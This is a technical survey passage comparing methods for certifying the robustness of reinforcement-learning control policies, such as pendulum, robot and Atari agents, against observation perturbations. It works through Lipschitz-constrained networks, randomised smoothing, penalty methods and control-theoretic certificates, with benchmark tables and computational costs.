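Here f is an ordinary network, ‖∇f(x)‖ is its slope at x and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A second small network computes K(x), the intended slope at that observation, and a term in the loss keeps K small.

Dividing by the slope of f keeps the slope of y down in most places but does not guarantee a global bound. If K is constant and f is a ReLU network, f consists of linear pieces, and y has a slope of at most K within each piece. But the divisor can jump at the border between two pieces. For example, f(x) = 1 + x + relu(x) has a slope of 1 to the left of zero and 2 to the right, so y drops from K to K/2 at x = 0 and has no finite Lipschitz constant. With a smooth activation, the jump becomes a ramp whose steepness depends on the weights. A variable K(x) adds its own slope, and the loss discourages large values of K without ruling them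 out.

Christmann and colleagues tested smoothing methods in simulation and on a real four-legged robot, with nine training runs for each setting. The best method combined LipsNet with a smoothness penalty. It reduced the oscillation of the commands by 26.8 per cent compared with an ordinary policy, and its worst loss of performance was 2.8 per cent. They say they measured only the visible oscillations, not the smoothness of the function itself. They also tested "local" spectral normalisation, which normalises only the output layer. The other layers can still amplify perturbations, so this method gives no bound on the policy's sensitivity.

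The successor, *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), handles sensor noise and the policy's own steepness separately. A trainable filter suppresses the frequencies in the observations that contain mostly noise, and a penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of the policy's slopes, keeps the rest of the network smooth. The paper reports the best noise robustness and smoothest actions so far, in simulation and on real hardware. But a Jacobian penalty is a form of loss regularisation, so like the gradient penalties for walking robots, it encourages a low Lipschitz constant but does not guarantee one.

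### Deeper networks and policies with memory

Sandwich layers get their tighter bound from a more complicated formula for the weights. Kuang and colleagues use the simple product of norms and change the activation instead. Each neuron with input x outputs both cos x and sin x. When x changes slightly, the pair moves along a circle by exactly that amount, so the activation never shrinks a perturbation. The pair also replaces biases, since any shifted sine wave is a weighted sum of cos x and sin x. The weights therefore capture the effect of biases, which Sandwich bounds ignore.

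Kuang and colleagues report a lower classification loss than Sandwich, AOL and two other kinds of Lipschitz layer for most of the bounds they tested. Their method imposes the bound as a constraint during training instead of building it into the network. Anyone can still check the finished network's bound by multiplying the norms of its layers. They tested the method on classifiers and image compression, so whether it is useful for reinforcement learning, where the training data change constantly, is still an open question.

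For a policy with memory, a useful certificate must cover the whole sequence of observations, because errors can build up over time. Suppose a policy keeps a running value hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + oₜ, where oₜ is the current observation. With a = 0.9, a constant error of 0.01 in the observations changes h by at most 0.1. With a = 1.1, a single error of 0.01 grows to more than 1 within 50 steps, although each update amplifies it by only 10 per cent. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) extends built-in guarantees to models with memory. It parameterises them so that any parameter values give a stable model with a limit on how strongly errors in the input sequence affect the output sequence.

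## When does a bound on the action bound what the system does?

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a sensor error can change the pendulum's torque at a single step. The changed torque moves the pendulum to a slightly different angle, where the policy chooses a different torque again, even if the sensors are accurate by then. Using a Lipschitz bound to limit where the pendulum can end up therefore requires some knowledge of how the system responds to its state and its commands. The return certificates based on random noise need no model of this process.

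### How an error grows from step to step

Suppose that a change in the system's state changes the next state by at most Lx times as much, and a change in the command changes it by at most Lu times as much. Compare two runs from the same starting state, one with accurate observations and one with perturbations of size up to ε. Let e be the distance between their states at some step. The policy's two observations then differ by at most e + ε, and its commands by at most γ(e + ε), where γ is the policy's Lipschitz bound. The distance at the next step is therefore at most

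Lx·e + Lu·γ(e + ε) = (Lx + Lu·γ)e + Lu·γ·ε.

The table applies this formula repeatedly with Lu = 0.05 and ε = 0.1.

| Lx | Policy bound γ | Growth factor per step | Bound on e after 20 steps | Bound on e in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.20 | 3.7 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.17 | none |
| 0.9 | 4 | 1.10 | 1.1 | none |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

A policy bound of 1 gives a guarantee that holds for any number of steps when Lx is 0.9. When Lx is 1, the same policy bound gives an acceptable limit on e after 20 steps, but after the pendulum's 200 steps the limit is about 1,700, which is too large to be useful. The growth factor stays below 1 only if γ is less than (1 − Lx)/Lu. The usefulness of a policy bound over long episodes therefore depends on the system's own stability.

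The formula can also be far too pessimistic, because γ limits the size of a change in the command but not its direction. Suppose the next state is x + 0.05u and the policy is u = −4x. The formula gives a growth factor of 1.2, but the command pushes the state back towards zero, so the actual factor is 0.8 and observation perturbations of up to 0.1 never move the state by more than 0.1. The policy u = +4x has the same Lipschitz constant and does drive the state away from zero by 20 per cent per step, so a proof that uses only γ has to allow for that growth.

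### From changed actions to lost reward

Zhang and colleagues connect a policy's sensitivity directly to its value, without Lipschitz constants for the system. Their theorem limits the value that a policy can lose, from any starting state, to

α · max D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + β/(1 − β)²] · max|R|.

Here β is the discount factor, R is the reward for one step, and D is the total variation distance between the policy's action distributions at a state s and at an allowed perturbation ŝ of s. The maximum covers all states and their allowed perturbations.

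For β = 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward. The value always lies between −100 and +100 times the largest reward, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200 times that reward. The theorem is therefore informative only if perturbations change the action distribution by less than about 1 per cent in every state. If the pendulum's torque is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, moving its mean by 0.013 newton metres changes the distribution by 1 per cent. A Lipschitz bound of 4 guarantees a shift this small only for perturbations of up to 0.003. For a deterministic policy, any change in the command raises the distance between the action distributions to 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

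A different argument gives a better constant. If perturbations change the action distribution by at most d, one can match an attacked run with an unattacked run so that they take the same action with probability at least 1 − d at each step. Until their actions first differ, the two runs have the same states and rewards. For rewards between 0 and R, adding up the possible losses after that point gives a total of at most

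R·d / [(1 − β)(1 − β + βd)].

With β = 0.99 and d = 1 per cent, this is 50R out of a possible 100R, compared with the theorem's bound of 198R. With d = 0.1 per cent, the figures are 9R and 20R. The improved bound is still weak because it assumes that one changed action can ruin the rest of the episode.

By the same argument, the two runs can first separate only in a state that the policy also reaches without an attack, so a large change in action probabilities elsewhere does no harm. A refined bound would weight the largest change at each state by how often the policy visits that state. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), which uses the same formal model, defines the largest change separately for each state.

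### The small-gain condition

Control theory has an older tool for feedback loops, the small-gain theorem. It measures a signal by the square root of its summed squares over all time steps. A system's gain is the largest possible ratio between the size of its output signal and the size of its input signal. If the controlled system has gain G and the policy has a Lipschitz bound γ, an error that travels once around the loop returns at most Gγ times as large. When Gγ is less than 1, the repeated trips add up to a finite total. For a system that starts at its equilibrium, with a policy that outputs zero there, observation errors of total size v then move the state by a total of at most

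Gγv / (1 − Gγ).

For the system in the table with Lx = 0.9 and Lu = 0.05, the gain is at most 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. The theorem therefore requires γ < 2, as does the step-by-step formula.

Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*, used the theorem to choose a policy's bound before training it with PPO. They tested it on a linear model of a small-scale airliner developed by NASA. The model's gain is 30.8, so the policy's bound had to be below 0.032. They gave each of the network's three weight matrices a norm of 0.31, for a product of 0.030. The resulting policy was stable by construction but did not control the aircraft well enough. An ordinary PPO policy for the same task had norms of 9.6, 9.4 and 2.4, whose product is about 7,000 times as large. Such products overstate a network's real slope, but the difference still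 shows that the condition excludes many policies.

The small-gain method cannot handle an upright pendulum. The pendulum falls over by itself, so even a tiny push produces an unbounded response in the linear model. The gain is therefore infinite, and no positive γ satisfies the small-gain condition.

Takase and colleagues therefore propose a second method, which normalises only the hidden layers and checks stability after training. The check relies on activation functions being almost linear for small inputs. For inputs z between −0.5 and 0.5, tanh(z) lies between 0.92z and z, but for inputs up to 3 it can be as low as 0.33z. Small norms in the hidden layers keep these inputs small. Software then searches for a matrix P such that xᵀPx decreases at every step from any state x inside the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1. If it finds one, every run that starts inside the ellipsoid returns to the equilibrium.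 This check uses the policy's actual weights, so it accounts for the direction in which the policy pushes the system.

On the aircraft, the second method performed almost as well as ordinary PPO and had a larger proved region of stability. Its norms were 1, 1 and 24, so the policy's overall bound was about 800 times the one the small-gain method imposed. On the pendulum, it matched ordinary PPO, and smaller hidden norms gave larger stable regions but slower learning. The pendulum regions come from a single training run. Both proofs apply to the linear models, not to the full motion of a pendulum or an aircraft. The ellipsoid covers different starting states but not sensor errors that continue during the run.

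### Learned certificates for nonlinear systems

When the equations of a nonlinear system are known, a second neural network can serve as the certificate. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use one to prove that a policy reaches a target region without first entering an unsafe region, with probability at least p. The certificate V assigns a positive number to every state and must meet three conditions:

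- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches the target, the expected value of V falls by at least a fixed amount at every step, wherever V is below 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.99, the system can become unsafe only if V rises from 1 to 100. A positive quantity whose average never increases has at most a 1 per cent chance of doing this. V also cannot fall forever without becoming negative, so the remaining runs must reach the target.

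A computer cannot check these conditions at infinitely many states. The verifier divides the state space into cells, calculates the expected next value of V from the centre of each cell, and uses Lipschitz bounds to cover the rest. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be the Lipschitz bounds of the certificate, the system and the policy. Moving the starting state by a distance τ changes the expected next value by at most τK, where

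K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1).

The 1 accounts for the direct effect of the state on the next state, and L_π accounts for its effect through the policy's action. The expected next value at the centre must therefore be more than τK below the lowest value of V in the cell, which interval bound propagation bounds from below. If a cell fails, the verifier either splits it or returns it to training as a counterexample. Training then adjusts both the certificate and the policy, so the policy that passes may differ from the one that reinforcement learning produced.

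Badings and colleagues assume that the policy observes the true state, but the same calculation extends to perturbed observations. A perturbation of size ε changes the next value of V by at most L_V · L_f · L_π · ε. If the check requires this much extra margin in every cell, the certificate holds for any sequence of such perturbations, including one chosen by an adaptive adversary. With L_V = 10, L_f = 1 and ε = 0.01, the extra margin is 0.4 for a policy bound of 4 and 0.1 for a bound of 1. A smaller policy bound therefore makes it easier to certify the whole system, provided the policy still decreases V.

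The difficulty is the number of cells, which grows in proportion to K raised to the number of state dimensions. Halving K cuts the number to a quarter in two dimensions and to a sixteenth in four. Badings and colleagues reduce K in two ways. They train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which for p = 0.999999 has to rise from 0 to 13.8, whereas V itself would have to rise from 1 to a million. They also calculate tighter Lipschitz bounds by weighting each neuron according to its effect on the output and by treating a ReLU as the average of x and |x|. For their example network with two hidden neurons, the product of norms is 10 and the new bound is 4, the exact Lipschitz constant.

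Their policies and certificates each have three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The table gives the highest probability verified and the average time, not counting the policy's initial training. The highest probability tested in two and three dimensions was 99.9999 per cent.

| Task | State dimensions | Verified probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
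| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 seconds |
| Preliminary test | 4 | 99.99% | up to 90 minutes, in 5 of 10 runs |

Without the two improvements, the method verified the pendulum only at 80 per cent, in 721 seconds. The initial policies for these tests came from PPO with a penalty on large Lipschitz constants. Pendulum policies trained by four other algorithms without this penalty took 334 to 708 seconds to verify at 99.9999 per cent, and many of them failed under another setting of the verifier's training loss. The penalty probably helped, although the learning algorithms also differed.

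An earlier version of the work, *Learning-Based Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Policies* (2024), starts with a grid of a million points, or about 1,000 along each axis for a two-dimensional system. The same spacing in four dimensions would need a trillion points, so this approach is infeasible for a policy that acts on camera images.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

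*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* reduces the number of regions to check by using bounds on higher derivatives. It trains a policy together with a Lyapunov function, a certificate that must decrease along every path of the system until the state is close to its target. Both are Lipschitz networks, and their fixed bound also makes it possible to bound the certificate's second and third derivatives. A bound based only on the slope has an error proportional to the width of a region. Using second derivatives makes the error shrink with the square of the width, and using third derivatives makes it shrink with the cube, so fewer splits are needed. The paper applies the method to six simulated systems, including a pole on a cart, a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and a robot arm.

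This certificate covers any disturbance of the motion up to a known size, so it can also cover sensor errors. If the policy's bound is γ, an observation error of size ε changes the command by at most γε, and the system's motion by at most γε times its sensitivity to commands. Suppose this sensitivity is 1 and the certificate allows disturbances of size 0.1 in the directions the motors act. It then covers observation errors of up to 0.025 if γ is 4, and up to 0.05 if γ is 2.

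*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) trains certificates for groups of connected agents, such as vehicles that follow one another. Its robust version also assumes that each agent's controller has a Lipschitz constant. The training loss penalises differences from an existing policy so that the certified controller keeps most of that policy's performance.

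*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) avoids dense grids by using random samples to train the last layer of a certificate network, which is much easier to scale to more dimensions. Methods of this kind guarantee, with high confidence, that the certificate's conditions hold everywhere except in a small region, whose volume shrinks as the number of samples grows. An exception like this may be acceptable for random disturbances, but an adversary might be able to steer the system into that region, where nothing is guaranteed.

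### Policies that need to react sharply

A Lipschitz bound that is too small can prevent a policy from stabilising a system. The pendulum that Takase and colleagues use weighs 0.15 kilograms and is 0.5 metres long, so near the top gravity's torque grows by 0.735 newton metres per radian of tilt. The motor's torque must grow faster than this to hold the pendulum upright, so no policy with a bound below 0.735 can do it. When Takase and colleagues limited both hidden layers to a norm of 0.5, training raised the norm of the unrestricted output layer to 6.8, for an overall bound of 1.7. If they had limited that layer to 0.5 as well, the bound would have been 0.125 and the pendulum would have fallen.

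Other tasks need an abrupt switch rather than just a steep response. Suppose a car approaches a post and must choose one steering command between −1 and +1, where anything weaker than 0.5 either way leads to a collision. A continuous policy that steers left on one side and right on the other must pass through the commands in between. With a Lipschitz bound of 4 per metre, the commands that are too weak cover a band of starting positions at least 0.25 metres wide, and every car that starts there hits the post. A larger bound allows a narrower band but never removes it.

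The pendulum's ideal policy also switches abruptly. In tests by Barbara and colleagues, a bound of 3 was too small for it, but a bound of 4 barely reduced the return. Smoothing the switch probably loses little because, near a switching line, pushing left and pushing right lead to almost the same return, and a weaker push is only slightly worse than either. In front of the post, the two extreme commands are also equally good, but the command halfway between them is the worst available. Whether a nearly optimal smooth policy exists depends on whether these intermediate commands are acceptable.

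This objection has less force for policies that choose from a list of actions. Their scores must change gradually, but the chosen action can still switch from full left to full right. For continuous commands, a designer can choose a larger bound. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* recommends this for the policy, since dividing its commands by 10 to meet a smaller bound would produce a different and perhaps useless controller. The Lyapunov function that serves as the certificate does not need a larger bound, because dividing it by 10 also divides its Lipschitz constant by 10 and leaves it valid.

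The policy that is best with accurate sensors is not always the right standard when observations are perturbed. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which an adversary can make this policy choose the wrong action every time, so that it earns nothing, while a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some reward. They also prove that under the strongest attack there may be no single policy that is best in every state, so a designer may have to give up reward in some states to protect it in others.

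## How do the three families compare in conservatism and cost?

The table shows what one can prove about a finished policy with each method.

| Method | What one can prove | For which inputs | Confidence | Norm | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, average command | Limit on the change in the command | All observations | Certain for the exact average; sampling adds error | ℓ2 | Network outputs with known limits |
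| Smoothing, discrete action | The action stays the same | One observation at a time | Statistical, such as 90% or 99.9% | ℓ2 | Network outputs |
| Smoothing, whole episode | Lower bound on the mean return or a percentile | Episodes from the simulated starting states | 95% in published tests | ℓ2, usually as a total for the episode | Network outputs and a simulator |
| Smoothing with tree search | Lowest return | One starting state, no randomness | Falls as the search grows | ℓ2 at each step | Network outputs and a simulator that can go back to earlier states |
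| Penalty on output ranges, with a check after training | The action stays the same, or a limit on the command | One observation at a time | Certain | Usually ℓ∞ | All weights |
| Penalty on sampled differences or slopes | Nothing | – | – | – | – |
| Penalty on the product of layer norms | Limit on the change in the output | All observations | Certain | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | All weights |
| Lipschitz network | Limit on the change in the output, and a certified radius for discrete actions | All observations | Certain | ℓ2, or ℓ∞ for SortRL | Special layers from the start of training |

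Access to the network may determine the choice of method. Smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works even if a supplier keeps the weights secret. Computing output ranges requires all the weights. A Lipschitz network must be built with special layers from the start, but it can be trained to imitate an existing policy, as in SortRL.

The choice of norm can change which certificate is larger. In Pong, SA-MDP's certificates cover every image in which each pixel changes by at most one grey level, which can amount to an ℓ2 change of 0.33. The smoothed S-DQN agent built on RADIAL has an average certified radius of 0.104, less than a third of that. But if an attacker changes only one pixel, a radius of 0.104 covers a change of 26 grey levels, while SA-MDP's certificate covers only one.

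### A bound of 4 from noise and from architecture

For a torque between −1 and 1, averaging over noise with standard deviation σ gives a Lipschitz bound of about 0.8/σ. To match the pendulum network that Barbara and colleagues trained, which has a bound of 4, σ must be 0.2. Wu and colleagues published a constant twice as large as necessary, which would give a σ of 0.4.

In the standard simulation's coordinates, noise with σ = 0.2 typically shifts the apparent tilt near the upright position by about 11 degrees, but shifts the velocity by only about 1 per cent of its range. With σ = 0.4, the tilt error is about 23 degrees. The averaged policy combines the torques that the original network would choose across this spread of tilts, so it cannot react to differences in tilt much smaller than the spread.

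Barbara and colleagues do not state how they scale the pendulum's observation, and the scaling changes what a bound of 4 means. If they divided the velocity by 8 before passing it to the network, the torque could change by at most 0.5 newton metres for each radian per second of change in velocity. The matching noise in the velocity would be 1.6 radians per second instead of 0.2. The bounds are comparable only if the noise and the network use the same coordinates.

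Even in the same coordinates, equal bounds do not allow the same policies. A network with a bound of 4 can increase the torque linearly from 0 at the switching line to 1 at a distance of 0.25. A policy smoothed with σ = 0.2 can reach only 0.79 at that distance, and needs a distance of 0.33 to reach 0.9. But the smoothed policy has the better guarantee when the torque is close to its limit. If the torque is 0.9, a perturbation of 0.1 can reduce it to 0.75 at worst under smoothing, whereas the network's bound allows a fall to 0.5.

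Unlike a Lipschitz network, the smoothed controller also has sampling error, because it estimates its average from samples. Near a point where the original policy switches between −1 and 1, an average of 100 samples has a standard deviation of about 0.1. A perturbation of 0.025 could change the exact average by the same amount. Using 10,000 samples reduces the standard deviation to 0.01.

One can also compare the two approaches over a whole episode if the Lipschitz policy draws its action at random using its scores. With a Lipschitz bound of γ on the vector of scores, a perturbation δ changes the action distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most γ²‖δ‖²/4. Divergences add up over the episode, so an adversary with a total budget of B can cause a total divergence of at most γ²B²/4, even if it adapts. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event changes by at most the square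 root of half the divergence, so the success rate falls by at most γB/√8.

For γ = 10 and B = 0.05, a Lipschitz policy that succeeds 95 per cent of the time without attack succeeds at least 77 per cent of the time under attack. Gaussian noise with σ = √2/γ, or about 0.14, gives the same limit on the divergence. For a smoothed policy with this noise and the same unattacked success rate, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues guarantees 90 per cent, which is stronger because the theorem uses the exact shape of the noise. However, the Lipschitz policy can act on observations without added noise, which may make it easier to reach 95 per cent. If the adversary has a fixed limit per step, B grows with the square root of the episode's length in both cases.

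### Loose proofs and excluded policies

A certificate may be weak because the proof is loose, and the policy is then more robust than the certificate guarantees. In that case, a better proof improves the certificate without changing the policy, as a semidefinite method did for the digit classifier of Kuang and colleagues.

A constraint can also exclude good policies, as a bound of 3 probably did for the pendulum. No proof can recover the lost reward, so the designer has to allow a larger bound, add less noise or choose a different architecture.

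In their analysis of behaviour cloning, Wu, Jin and colleagues bound the worst-case difference in reward between the expert and its copy by adding the copying error to the certified loss from perturbations. A lower Lipschitz target reduces the certified loss, but eventually the network becomes too smooth to follow the expert's sharper reactions, and the copying error grows. They also point out that a large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that a policy is fragile, because the policy may be steepest where a change in its output is harmless.

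A loose bound often rules out good policies, because designers set their constraints according to what they can prove. With the published smoothing constant, a designer who wants a bound of 4 for the pendulum would add twice the necessary noise and blur the switch over a band twice as wide. Spectral normalisation has a similar effect, because it limits a product of norms that overestimates the slope.

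For the average command, the smoothing bound is nearly tight, since a simple switch reaches it exactly. Most of smoothing's conservatism comes from the information that the noise destroys. In Wu and colleagues' tree search on Freeway, the convex SA-MDP agent's certified lowest return for perturbations of size 0.001 was 3 with σ = 0.005 but only 1 with much more noise. For perturbations of size 1.2, RADIAL's certified return was 2 with σ = 0.75 and 1 with σ = 1.0. The noise should therefore be no larger than the expected perturbations require.

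Certificates for whole episodes can be much looser for a particular game, as they were for full Pong.

Penalties on output ranges have both problems, because the ranges can be too wide and training against them discourages some good networks. RADIAL still scored highly in the Atari games, but its certificates there covered changes of only one grey level. Larger perturbations widen the ranges, so training has to exclude more networks to keep them narrow.

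A designer can find out which problem a policy has by analysing the same weights with a tighter method. If the certificate improves, the first proof was loose. If it stays weak and an attack succeeds just outside the certified perturbation size, the policy itself is sensitive. Retraining with a larger bound tests whether the original bound excluded better policies, but a higher return may also mean that the network became easier to train, as probably happened with spectral normalisation in Pong.

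### Running times

The times below come from different papers and machines, so small differences between them are not very informative. Kumar and colleagues used one NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card, and their certification times are for 10,000 episodes. Wu and colleagues used several cards, from the 1080 Ti to the 3090.

| Method and task | Training | Certification | Network evaluations per decision |
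|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing, Cartpole | 0.27 hours | 0.4 to 0.6 hours | 1 |
| Policy smoothing, one-round Pong | 11.1 hours | 1.1 to 1.3 hours | 1 |
| Policy smoothing, full Pong | 12.0 hours | 10.6 to 12.9 hours | 1 |
| Policy smoothing, Freeway | 14.2 hours | 3.8 hours | 1 |
| Averaged Q-values, Atari | None beyond the original network | 2.5 to 12.5 hours for ten episodes of 500 steps | 10,000 |
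| Tree search with averaged Q-values | None beyond the original network | A few hours to 5 days | 10,000 |
| RADIAL, Atari | 17 hours | About two passes per observation | 1 |
| SA-MDP with convex relaxation, Atari | 35 hours | One bound calculation per observation | 1 |
| Cayley or Sandwich network, Pong | Not reported | None for the Lipschitz bound | 1 |

An episode of one-round Pong took Kumar and colleagues 0.46 seconds at the lowest noise level, so 10,000 episodes took about 1.3 hours. An episode of Freeway took 1.36 seconds. The same episodes can be reused for every perturbation budget, because only B changes in the formula. A new noise level requires new episodes and a new network, since Kumar and colleagues add the noise during training. Training on Freeway was so unstable that they trained five networks at each noise level and kept the best. If the 14.2 hours are for a single run,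 training took about 71 hours per noise level.

Certifying a policy can take less time than attacking it thoroughly. In Mountain Car, an ordinary episode took less than a second, while an attacked one took up to 44 seconds because the attack searches for a perturbation at every step. All 10,000 certification episodes together took no longer than about 150 to 200 of the slowest attacked episodes.

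Averaging at every step takes much more computation. Wu and colleagues needed between 2 and 9 seconds for the 10,000 network evaluations behind a single Atari decision. The pendulum in Barbara and colleagues' tests needs a new torque every 0.05 seconds, so a 2-second delay would span 40 decisions. Averaging is practical with a small network, however. The ordinary pendulum network has four layers of 32 neurons and needs about 3,200 multiplications per evaluation, so 10,000 evaluations need about 32 million, which a modern processor can do within one time step.

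The tree search repeats the averaging at every state it visits, and Wu and colleagues consider the search unsuitable for long episodes or large sets of actions. They suggest saving time in Pong by skipping the steps in which the ball is flying between the paddles. They also suggest using an ordinary attack to find a low return early, so that the search can abandon branches that can't produce a lower one.

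Penalties on output ranges require most of their computation during training. If the controller also checks its decision at every step, computing interval bounds adds only about as much work as two network evaluations.

Cayley and Sandwich layers also add computation during training, because each layer requires a matrix inversion after every gradient step. This computation grows with the cube of the layer's width. It is trivial for the pendulum networks, which have 21 neurons per layer, but a layer of 512 neurons needs on the order of 100 million multiplications, roughly as many as passing 500 observations through the layer.

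The finished controller can avoid this extra computation because its weights no longer change. Barbara and colleagues note that one can turn a Sandwich network back into an ordinary one by multiplying each layer's outgoing matrix and the next layer's incoming matrix into a single matrix. The policy then runs as fast as an unconstrained network of the same shape.

A tight constraint may also require more training steps. Cayley and Sandwich policies needed more steps to learn to win at Pong as the bound decreased. Barbara and colleagues suspect that the Sandwich networks with a bound of 5 had not finished learning when training stopped.

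### A benchmark for smooth commands

Published comparisons usually cover only one or two of the three families. Barbara and colleagues compared Lipschitz layers with one another and with an unconstrained network, but not with smoothing or penalties. Nie and colleagues compared SortRL with three penalty methods, SA-MDP, RADIAL and WocaR. Sun and colleagues compared smoothed agents, including S-DQN, with the same three methods. The two papers used different attacks, so their scores cannot be used to determine whether SortRL or S-DQN is more robust.

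The broadest comparison of penalties and architectures is the 2024 benchmark by Christmann and colleagues, which measures how much the motor commands oscillate. It includes two penalties (CAPS and L2C2), two hybrids and three architectural methods: LipsNet, spectral normalisation of the output layer alone, and a method that Liu and colleagues designed for modelling three-dimensional shapes. Liu's method penalises the product of the layer norms and is the only one of the seven that directly controls a global Lipschitz bound.

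Each table entry gives the average return, then the smoothness score, where lower means less oscillation. Entries for Lunar, a simulated moon landing, give only the return. In ShadowHand a robot hand turns a cube, and in Velocity a four-legged robot walks at a requested speed.

| Method | Pendulum | ShadowHand | Velocity | Lunar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | −944; 0.77 | 5,025; 1.82 | 5.98; 0.40 | 170 |
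| CAPS | −940; 0.73 | 4,421; 1.63 | 5.99; 0.40 | −117 |
| L2C2 | −962; 0.73 | 5,190; 1.64 | 5.86; 0.52 | 192 |
| Spectral normalisation, output layer | −1,099; 0.40 | 166; 0.09 | 5.71; 0.35 | −126 |
| Liu's method | −1,056; 0.49 | 1,213; 1.28 | 5.34; 0.24 | 92 |
| LipsNet | −934; 0.94 | 4,784; 1.77 | 5.86; 0.30 | 114 |
| LipsNet with CAPS | −737; 0.31 | 3,923; 1.58 | 5.91; 0.28 | −304 |
| LipsNet with L2C2 | −870; 0.64 | 4,913; 1.57 | 5.83; 0.26 | −281 |

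On ShadowHand, normalising the output layer made the hand almost motionless, and Liu's method lost three quarters of the return. The constraints seem to exclude good policies, but the penalty weight may also have been too high. Liu's penalty always pushes the bound down, whereas the version by Wu, Jin and colleagues stops once the bound reaches its target. The benchmark doesn't report the final bounds, so we can't tell from it how much sensitivity the hand needs.

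Christmann and colleagues recommend LipsNet with L2C2, citing a 26.8 per cent reduction in oscillation and a worst-case loss in return of 2.8 per cent. Both figures exclude two of the eight tasks, Ant and Lunar, because their results varied so much. On Ant, the hybrid doubled the return from 833 to 1,684. On Lunar, it produced very smooth commands, but the return fell from 170 to −281. Christmann and colleagues suspect that the policy converged on smooth behaviour before it had learned to land. On a task like Lunar, a designer could therefore lose far more than 2.8 per cent of the return.

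The pendulum results are also weak evidence of how much return a fully trained policy loses by being smooth. Christmann and colleagues trained for only 150,000 steps, and even the best average return was −737, although well-trained policies reach about −150. The hybrids may have learned faster rather than reached a better compromise between smoothness and return. The L2C2 score for Velocity may be a misprint, since its mean and standard deviation are identical to those for another task.

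On the real four-legged robot, the methods differed less. Christmann and colleagues trained the policies with random changes to the robot's mass, the ground friction and the sensor readings, which alone made the commands considerably smoother. All seven methods reduced oscillation further when the robot walked at a requested speed, but several made it worse in the other two tasks, copying a recorded gait and standing on its hind legs. L2C2 gave the best results overall, both alone and combined with LipsNet.

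The researchers also lifted the robot or turned it over. The ordinary policy responded with bursts of rapid commands, which could damage the motors. The policy with LipsNet and L2C2 stopped moving until someone put the robot back on its feet. These tests lasted only a few seconds each and did not include deliberate attacks, so they show a practical benefit but provide no certificate.

### Combining noise, penalties and architecture

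A penalty can make a network easier to certify with randomised smoothing, as the penalties of SA-MDP and RADIAL did on Freeway. Wu and colleagues found agents that earned the same return under attack but had very different certificates, so testing the agents under attack would not always have revealed this benefit.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* combines loss regularisation and randomised smoothing during training. Four agents must reach their goals on an 8 by 8 grid, and each sees a 5 by 5 window with three binary values per cell. The basic method, Adv-PPO, trains on perturbed observations with an SA-MDP penalty and a penalty on random perturbations that takes less compute. The hybrid then continues training with a term that rewards a larger certified radius for the smoothed policy, taken from the image-classification method MACER.

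Ordinary PPO succeeded 95.8 per cent of the time without an attack, but only 2.5 per cent under the worst of 21 attack settings. Adv-PPO raised the worst result to 59.2 per cent, and the hybrid raised it to 77.5 per cent. Without an attack, they succeeded 96.7 and 95.0 per cent of the time, respectively. Averaged over all 21 settings, the hybrid's advantage over Adv-PPO was only 2.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 4.9). Adv-PPO gave the clearest gain, and the hybrid's extra term helped mainly against the strongest attacks.

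The certificates cannot explain this robustness. The strongest attack can change each of the 75 numbers by 0.2, which gives a perturbation of length 1.7. With smoothing noise of 0.10, even 10,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of less than 0.4. The agents also act without smoothing. Applying the extra term in a separate step after reinforcement learning made the success rate without attacks collapse.

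The author chose the MACER term partly because it needs one extra pass through the network for each batch, whereas another smoothing method would have roughly doubled the training time. The author rejected interval bound propagation because its ranges were too loose for a convolutional network of this size. The network's architecture stayed the same throughout, so the study doesn't test a Lipschitz network.

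For image classifiers, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combines noise with Lipschitz continuity in a single certified radius to try to narrow the gap between the robustness that smoothing can prove and the robustness seen under attack. It also gives a more efficient way to calculate the confidence intervals, and concludes that local Lipschitz continuity is crucial for tight certificates.

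The same idea gives a better bound for a motor command. Suppose a network has a Lipschitz bound of γ and a torque between −1 and 1. Its average over noise is steepest if the torque rises along a ramp of slope γ and is constant on both sides. Only noise that lands on the ramp contributes to the slope, so the averaged policy has the bound

γ · [2Φ(1/(γσ)) − 1].

With γ = 4 and σ = 0.2, each method alone guarantees a bound of 4, and together they guarantee 3.2. The combined controller must still average the network's outputs over many noisy copies of the observation at every step. A Sandwich network trained with a bound of 3.2 would give the same guarantee with one evaluation per step, if it can still learn the task.
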